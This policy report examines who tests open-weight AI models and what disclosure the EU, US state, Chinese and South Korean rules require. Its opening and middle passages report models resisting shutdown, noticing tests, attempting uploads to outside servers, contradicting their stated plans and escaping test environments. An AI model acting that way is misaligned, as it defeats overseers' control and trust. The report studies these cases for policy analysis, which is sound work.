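Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, between 4 and 25 October. It used DeepSeek's public API, and AsiaOne reports that the company gave it no money, free computing or special access. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

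The 39% and 40% figures are probably similar by coincidence, because the models and tests differed. The large drops suggest that these DeepSeek models resist shutdown mainly when their instructions or guardrails don't forbid it. A company running the weights could easily add such an instruction, but someone misusing the model would have no reason to. Fangcun AI also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

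Besides commissioned work, Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as the first of its kind by a third party in China. The platform tracks the risks of misuse and loss of control in leading models through benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis. Regular monitoring has an advantage over a single commission because the evaluator decides which models to test and when. The European AI Office recognised Concordia AI's experience by choosing it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have, though the invitation did not certify its results.

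### What Cohere could learn about Qwen

Cohere, the Canadian developer of the Command models, has a more obvious conflict of interest. It sells AI to businesses and governments and competes with Alibaba in open-weight models. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* describes Command A+, which Cohere released under Apache 2.0, the licence that most of Alibaba's Qwen models use. Cohere had announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, the German company that tested Chinese models on sensitive topics.

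On 26 October 2026, Cohere reported that a Qwen model had tried to send data to China during a security test (ChinaTechNews, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing*, 2026). Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as part of a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage site in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere was running the model in a sealed environment, which blocked the upload.

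The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent turns a week could still produce up to 100 such calls, each of which might reach an outside server unless blocked.

To investigate, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and collected hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. These percentages apply only after the model has begun such a command, which it almost never does unprompted. The rate in normal use is more than 20,000 times lower.

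A competitor's test can establish that a behaviour exists. Cohere named the model and described the task, so anyone can download the same weights and look for the same behaviour. Other developers had already noticed related problems. In August a user reported that a Qwen3.8 model produced unrequested links to Alibaba Cloud storage, and in September an agent project recorded 11 requests to addresses on one Alibaba host. These reports make it less likely that Cohere's set-up caused the result, though neither confirms the attempted upload.

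Cohere acknowledges that its test can't establish why the model did it. The behaviour could be left over from training, for example if Alibaba trained the model on logs from its own test machines without removing the addresses, or it could be a deliberate way to contact China. An accident seems more likely, since the model tried to upload only a test string and had no apparent trigger. But the low rate doesn't settle the question, because someone hiding a deliberate mechanism would also want it to appear rarely.

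The test also doesn't show whether the problem is unique to Qwen. That would require running the same prompts the same number of times on other companies' models, including Cohere's own, and ChinaTechNews mentions no such comparison. Cohere had a commercial reason to publish a bad result for Qwen and little reason to publish a good one. If several competitors tested Qwen and only the one that found a fault reported it, the public would get a distorted picture even though the report was accurate.

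Cohere advises security teams to block AI agents from the internet by default and to treat weights from elsewhere like unsigned software. This advice is sound whatever the explanation, and it applies equally to Cohere's own models.

### Who tests whose models

Most of the testers have some interest in the outcome, and many concentrate on Chinese models.

| Tester | Open-weight models tested | Possible interest |
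|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 for comparison | Payment from DeepSeek; joint work with Z.ai |
| Fangcun AI (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; Tencent's Hy4 before release | None reported with DeepSeek; worked with Tencent |
| CAISI (United States) | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, with gpt-oss for comparison | Part of a government that promotes American AI |
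| AISI (United Kingdom) | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models | Government body with no models to sell |
| SecureBio (United States) | gpt-oss, with DeepSeek R1 for comparison | Worked with OpenAI before the release |
| SaferAI (France) | GLM-5.2 | Opposes open release of dangerous capabilities |
| Cohere (Canada) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Sells competing models |

Chinese organisations test Chinese open-weight models and publish critical results. In October, AsiaOne described an assessment by Fangcun AI, a private body, as unusual for a Chinese group. Concordia AI, also private, published a longer assessment a month later. China's national standard requires tests of public chatbots but does not require the results to be published.

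American organisations have tested American open-weight models too. SecureBio tested gpt-oss before its release, and CAISI used the model as a point of comparison in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI has also published separate assessments of Chinese models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro placed the model about eight months behind the frontier.

Europe's open-weight models have received less of this attention. SaferAI and Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models, while AIAL in Dublin graded Mistral's summary of its training data, not the behaviour of its models. Mistral allowed time for government authorities to test Large 4 before its release, but such tests help the public only if someone publishes the results. AISI tests models for the British government but has few domestic models to examine, because none of the leading publishers of weights is British.

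Chinese researchers also test American models. *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University and other institutions in China, Australia and the United States, covers closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 had the best average on standard safety benchmarks, at 91.59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%. This ranking is more persuasive than it would be from an American agency, because a Chinese university has no national reason to rank American models first.

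CAISI's refusal tests of GLM-5.2, the joint government assessment of Kimi K3 and SaferAI all compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. The only American model in Concordia AI's comparison was also closed. None of these comparisons can separate the effect of a developer's country from the effect of openness.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is more useful here because it includes an American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from the security firm Superagent. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all three open-weight models, and the researchers attributed part of its lead to what the models exposed in their written reasoning. Since Nemotron also did worse than Claude, Chinese origin can't explain the whole difference. But one commissioned study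 with a single American open-weight model is weak evidence. A fairer test would run the same attacks on several open-weight models from each region, without service-layer guardrails.

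## What the law makes developers write, and who gets to read it

Outsiders usually test an open-weight model only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. A law can require the developer to write its own assessment before release, and can determine whether the public or only an authority may read it. The European Union, California and South Korea have such laws, but their strictest duties apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power. China's main rules apply to public AI services, whatever the size of the model.

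| Rules | Models covered | What the developer must write | Who sees it | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a training-data summary; above the threshold, a risk assessment too | Mostly the authorities; the public sees the data summary | Removes some duties below the threshold, none above it |
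| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | A transparency report; large companies add a safety framework and risk summaries | Mostly the public | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | The public and a regulator | None |
| China's 2023 Interim Measures | Public generative AI services, at any size | A security assessment and a filing | The authorities; the public sees a list of services | Weights without a service are largely outside the rules |
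| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Above 10^26 operations, with further conditions | The results of risk management | The science ministry | No special rule |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Signatories' most advanced models | A safety framework | The public, with exceptions | None |

### Counting operations

The thresholds refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. About two of the six are used to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate counts only those.

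Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 30 trillion, or 1.26 × 10^25 operations. That is 26% above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
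| The example | 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Computing power is easy to define in a statute, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 with comparatively little extra training, so R1 was well below the threshold even though it performed close to the best models in January 2025. Llama 3.1, an older and weaker model, was well above the threshold.

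It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model crosses the EU's training-compute threshold. They can count the parameters in published weights, but only the developer knows how many tokens it used in training. A model with 70 billion active parameters crosses the threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens, so outsiders can't tell which duties apply if the developer doesn't disclose the token count.

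### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they cover models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters takes roughly 10^23 operations. Offering the weights for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, wherever the developer is based.

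The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives every such developer four duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities, which can request it
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law
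- to publish a summary of the content used for training

Only the summary has to be public. The first two duties do not apply to a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A developer outside the EU that meets these conditions does not have to appoint a representative in the EU either.

The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. The licence must let people use, change and share the model without monetisation. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence should qualify, but Mistral's licence for Large 4 probably does not, because companies that sell access to the model need a separate licence. The article leaves open whether a licence that forbids harmful uses still qualifies. If it does not, developers of smaller models who follow Chae and colleagues' advice to attach a use policy to the licence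 would lose the exemption and have more paperwork.

For models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, a developer owes less safety documentation if it gives the weights away than if it sells access to them. The Commission justifies this by saying that open models support research and are transparent by nature, which is only partly true. Anyone can test published weights, but the weights do not show which tests the developer ran or what it removed from the training data. The technical documentation set out in *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes how the developer cleaned and filtered its data. A developer in Moonshot's position would have to record there what security material it had cut, unless the exemption applied.

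#### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this class if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The Commission can also add an equally capable model trained with less computation, which is how a successor to R1 could fall outside the exemption.

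A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The developer of the example model might well succeed. A total of 1.26 × 10^25 was large when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, but the most advanced models now use more computation.

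If the Commission disagrees, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires the developer to test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its computers from theft. The developer's technical documentation must also describe its evaluations in detail, including the results, the criteria and how it looked for limitations. The AI Office must keep whatever it receives confidential.

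Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.

Under the other rule, as the Commission interprets it, people who alter a model take on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For the example model, that is 4.2 × 10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone can therefore remove a model's refusals and publish the result without having to give the AI Office any documents, even though the original developer's safety results no longer apply to the altered model. A lower limit would also burden thousands of harmless adaptations, so the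 better remedy is to make the original developer test what happens when others alter its model.

### The EU's model report

The *Code of Practice* (2025) comes close to requiring that test. Outside experts led its drafting, and developers can sign it to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's December policy defines the same four in very similar terms.

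By the time a signatory releases a model, it must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The contents go well beyond those of any model card described so far:

- why the remaining risk is acceptable, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the reasoning would fail
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- every test result relevant to systemic risks, with the methods, the scoring and any human baseline
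- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each of those tests
- all the safeguards and their limitations
- the topics on which the model should refuse
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples are a good idea because they let a reader see whether the model failed a task, refused it or ran out of time, whereas a company can choose flattering examples for a model card. The report also has to include the safety margin, whereas DeepSeek's policy puts it in an internal record.

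Signatories to the Code must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its developer presumably has to do something like the worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI did on gpt-oss. But the Code does not explicitly require that test, and a developer could argue that the relevant attackers lack the money or skill for it. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and holding the weights back at first, both of which Chinese developers and Mistral have since tried.

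Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they have searched and found nobody suitable or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. The evaluators must do their work before the release, because the developer has to take it into account when deciding whether to release the model.

#### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

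There is a strong case that a summary is always necessary for an open-weight model, because the companies that run it have to supply their own filters and cannot do that sensibly without knowing where the model's built-in safeguards fail. But the Code has no special rule for open weights here, so the developer is the first to judge what is necessary.

A signatory can skip the summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that scores no higher than a reference model on the relevant tests and poses no new kind of risk. This resembles the lowest level in DeepSeek's scheme, but DeepSeek compares its candidate with the strongest open-weight model available, however careless that model's developer was. The Code keeps a rival's reckless release from lowering the standard for everyone else by requiring that the reference model was on the market before July 2025 or went through a full risk assessment,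 with a report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well.

The Code's rules on theft do depend on the strongest open-weight model. A company need not protect a model less capable than one anyone can already download. Its duty to protect any model ends when it publishes the weights, which is sensible because anyone can then download them.

The Code is voluntary. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign it, while Özcan and colleagues write that Mistral had reportedly committed to it. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Cohere, but no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that they meet them by other means.

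### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that it can demand documents, order a company to fix a problem and have a model taken off the market. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

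The Commission can download an open-weight model and evaluate it without the developer's permission. It still needs records that do not come with the weights, such as earlier test results and the amount of computing power used. An order to withdraw the model could make European companies stop offering it, but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, found the office's approach before August very cooperative.

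Limited capacity constrains the office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026: *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

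A related weakness is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three non-profits, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers, that calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verifying computing power matters most for open-weight models near the 10^25 threshold, because a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 instead of 1.1 × 10^25 can avoid the systemic-risk duties and, with the right licence, most of the others.

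### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Chae and colleagues point out that the California and EU laws therefore leave most open-weight models without any mandatory disclosure of safety risks.

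California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers open-weight releases through its definition of "deploy". A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights plainly fits this definition, so an open-weight developer must produce the same documents as a closed one and publish them no later than the weights.

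How much it must publish depends on its size.

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | What it must publish |
|---|---|
| Any | Website, means of contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use |
| With affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same, plus a safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |

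Nothing in the first row concerns safety tests. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could publish the weights of one of the world's most capable models and would need only a page of basic facts to comply. Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a downloadable model is, but the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, and it acknowledged in the text that they might need rules later.

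The law lets large companies publish the required information in a model card. Meta promised a full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open "soon". If the model is above the threshold, Meta could publish that report later, but the summaries had to be in the model card or another public document when the weights came out.

Companies largely decide what the summaries contain. SB 53 covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for these risks, but the state does not set them or prescribe any tests. The developer must follow its own framework and may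 not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The definition also contains a limited test of marginal risk. A company need not count the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, provided the source is "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A rival's open-weight release therefore does not loosen the standard for dangerous information, whereas under DeepSeek's scheme it can.

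Some documents stay confidential. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All developers of models above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. In practice, this reporting duty is much weaker for open-weight models because the developer cannot monitor their use. Developers can redact public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must generally explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

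New York's RAISE Act will add little to what the public can read when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March brought the act close to California's SB 53, with the same threshold and kind of transparency report. Large developers will have to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, and all covered developers will have 72 hours to report incidents. The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so New York could later require more than California without passing a new law.

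The amendments removed three provisions that would have mattered more. The original act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly independent audit with a redacted version for the public, and covered smaller models that developers had trained on the outputs of a frontier model. Many open-weight models are made this way, and the final version covers them only if their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

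The state laws' reach abroad is uncertain. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's law has no explicit territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws do not apply outside the state. It would be hard to determine whether either law covers a Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face, an American site.

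### Federal review and the threat to state laws

No general federal law requires developers to document a model's dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration has since started a voluntary safety review. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that it apparently excludes both American and Chinese open-weight models. He attributes this partly to Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies, which lobbied against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

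MacCarthy considers the exclusion a mistake and uses Meta as his example. During a security test in the summer, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of a newer version, and he sees no reason why that version should face less scrutiny just because people could download it.

A review of an open-weight model's safeguards can measure what the model is able to do once they are removed, and this measurement is more useful when they are easier to remove. That is a better reply than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that such a review is pointless because users can strip the safeguards out. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, but this is weak because the provider of a closed model can still step in.

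The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was also urging Congress to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws remain valid until Congress or a court acts. If Congress overrode them without a replacement, American developers of open-weight models would have no general legal duty to publish anything about catastrophic risks.

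### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, with no computing threshold. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on the particular dangers of advanced AI.

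Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment, which includes the refusal test described earlier. In practice, these services include most general chatbots. The provider must file the assessment with the provincial internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial regulator passes the application to the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

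The Cyberspace Administration publishes a list of registered services and the companies that run them, but not the assessments. The list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. A person in China can find out that a chatbot is registered, but not how it scored or which questions it was asked.

The measures do not clearly cover weights released on their own. They define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through an API, and they exclude companies and research bodies that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A developer that only uploads weights runs no service, so the more natural reading is that the duty falls on whoever puts the model into a public product. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot must register their chatbots, but the measures do not require them to release the assessments with their weights.

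Registration still affects weights indirectly. The 2024 technical document that became China's national standard required a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model to use a registered one. A developer that wanted Chinese businesses to build on its weights therefore had good reason to register, even if it had no chatbot of its own.

China's trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, come closer to regulating development. Organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee of at least seven people and register it with the government. DeepSeek's new ethics committee also has a minimum of seven members, so these rules may partly explain its form. The rules also call for members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek's policy makes outside experts optional, according to press accounts. The committees'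 reviews are not public.

The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, deals more directly with the dangers in this comparison, including loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons. It also recognises that flaws in an open model can spread to models built on it. But it is guidance, with no filing requirement or penalties. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but they also don't require documentation for individual models. The export limits on vulnerability-finding tools that the government proposed in October could affect open weights much more, because a developer cannot restrict the export of a file that anyone in the world can download. These limits would restrict releases but would not improve their documentation.

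### South Korea and the Seoul commitments

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Operators of very large AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. The Act has no general exemption for open weights, and it does not require operators to publish what they submit.

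The threshold is far above the amount of compute South Korean open-weight developers have typically used to train a model. LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, less than 3% of the threshold. Companies with models below the threshold mainly have to tell users that a product relies on generative AI and label its output. The penalties are also light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year.

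South Korea also hosted the summit that produced the main international promise on safety documents. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined over the following months. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and Amazon published theirs that month. Each framework had to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Signatories can withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

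| Place | Open-weight developers that signed | Developers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia | Ai2 |
| China | Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent |
| Europe | Mistral | The Swiss institutions behind Apertus |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| South Korea | | LG AI Research, Upstage |
| The Gulf | Technology Innovation Institute | |

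The commitments make no separate provision for open weights, and nobody enforces them. Z.ai signed, but more than a year later the Future of Life Institute found no reported tests for dangerous capabilities in its GLM-4.6 model. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed separate Chinese industry commitments, which included red-teaming and greater transparency but also had no legal force.

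### What the developer of the example model would owe

The table applies these rules to the model with 70 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. It assumes the developer releases the model in December 2026 under Apache 2.0 and has signed no voluntary code.

| Place | If it only publishes the weights | If it also runs a public chatbot there |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice to the Commission, technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public training-data summary, and all the systemic-risk duties | The same, and it must tell users that they are dealing with AI |
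| California | Nothing under SB 53 | Nothing under SB 53 |
| New York | Nothing, now or after 1 January 2027 | Nothing, now or after 1 January 2027 |
| US federal government | No general duty | No general duty |
| China | No clear duty to file | A security assessment and registration |
| South Korea | No safety results for the ministry | It must tell users that the service relies on generative AI |

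The only document that the developer certainly has to publish about the model is the training-data summary required by the EU, which need not cover dangerous capabilities. The AI Office can see far more. A hospital in Lyon that downloads the weights has no general right to that information, although a company that builds a product on the model is entitled to a description of the model's capabilities and limits.

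Training on 20 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would remove most of the EU duties as well, because the total would fall to 8.4 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 threshold. Unless the Commission designated the model, the open-source exemption would leave its developer with only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. If the developer then spent another 1.7 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, the exemption would end and the systemic-risk duties would begin, because the threshold applies to all the training together and the total would be 1.01 × 10^25.

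## Why disclosure differs between developers and countries

The law lets most developers of open-weight models publish very little about dangerous capabilities, and until autumn 2026 most Chinese developers did so. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

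The review covered only Chinese companies, so it can't show how far they trail American or European ones. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. They also released an average of about 95 models each, so the total must include many minor variants that few people would expect to have a safety report.

The table lists seven possible causes of differences in disclosure and what one would expect to see if each were important.

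| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Companies under the same law publish similar documents, and practice changes when a law takes effect |
| Reporting to a regulator | Companies give officials results that they keep from the public |
| Distance from the frontier | The strongest models have the fullest safety documents |
| Money and safety staff | Richer companies publish more |
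| Commercial reasons for releasing weights | Documents contain what customers and investors want to read |
| Publishing customs and audience | A company's documents look alike from one release to the next |
| Political pressure | Companies publish more when governments show concern |

### Law and regulators

Companies in the same country face much the same law, so law can't explain the differences between them. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to test how dangerous others could make it, while Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Chinese companies differed too. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, compared four Chinese model families.

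| Model family | Developer's approximate value | First technical report | Safety content the brief mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | $380 billion (whole group) | 2 weeks after launch | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $15 billion (speculative) | 2 days after launch | 12 pages, with a later peer-reviewed paper |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | $4 billion | 2.5 weeks after launch | A section on safety evaluations |
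| Z.ai's GLM-4.5 | $5.6 billion | 1.5 weeks after launch | None |

Moonshot included a safety section in mid-2025 although no Chinese rule required one. Alibaba and Z.ai, under the same rules, apparently did not.

The timing of American disclosures also suggests that law was not the original cause. Meta and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025 because they had promised to at the Seoul summit. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, took effect nearly a year later. OpenAI published its gpt-oss tests five months before the law took effect. The law may still have had some effect on companies that disclosed less. In July 2026, six months after it took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Meta with a framework that gave more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats.

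In Europe, the threat of fines may have influenced disclosure more than the legal duty did. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further capability testing. The AI Act's duties began the next month, but the model card for Mistral Large 3 that December still contained no safety test. Mistral published refusal rates and hacking scores with Large 4 in October 2026, two months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. However, Large 4 was also much better at hacking than earlier Mistral models, so the company had more to report.

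China's rules had even less visible effect on what companies published. The ethics-review rules that may have shaped DeepSeek's committee came into force in December 2023, three years before DeepSeek publicly described the committee.

Reporting to regulators explains part of the Chinese pattern. Remler notes in *Red Lines* (2026) that China's rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concludes that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports give Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some measures. A Chinese company can therefore be fairly open with its government while telling the public almost nothing.

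Official testers also withhold results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but it has left the names out of most of the results it reports. It relies on an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, and they may cooperate only if they remain anonymous.

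Confidential reporting could explain why Chinese companies don't publish the refusal rates they measure for the regulator. It can't explain why they published no tests for biological weapons or hacking, because the standard behind the filings doesn't require those tests. The EU's AI Office also receives detailed reports that the public never sees, so confidential reporting isn't unique to China.

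### Capability, money and openness

The strength of a model does not seem to explain how much its developer discloses. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a ranking from 4 December 2025, based on millions of users' votes, in which Mistral Large 3 and 22 models from five Chinese companies scored above gpt-oss-120b. Yet OpenAI had published far more about the dangers of gpt-oss than Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral had about their models. Popularity with users is a crude measure of dangerous ability, but the mismatch between ranking and disclosure is large.

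OpenAI's experience with stronger closed models probably influenced its disclosure about gpt-oss more than the model's rank did. The company had already written tests and thresholds for models such as o3 and could reuse them. Google had similar experience but reported less about Gemma 3, so experience makes full disclosure easier but does not guarantee it.

A comparison of open and closed models from the same company helps to show whether openness itself reduces disclosure.

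| Company | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss: tests of the released model and of versions trained to be dangerous | GPT-5: tests in all four areas the Future of Life Institute checked |
| Google | Gemma 3: questions on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge | Gemini 2.5 Pro: expert questioning, hacking challenges and research tasks as well |
| Alibaba | Qwen family: model cards with few safety terms | Qwen3-Max: no reported tests; Qwen4-Max: safety measures described without figures |

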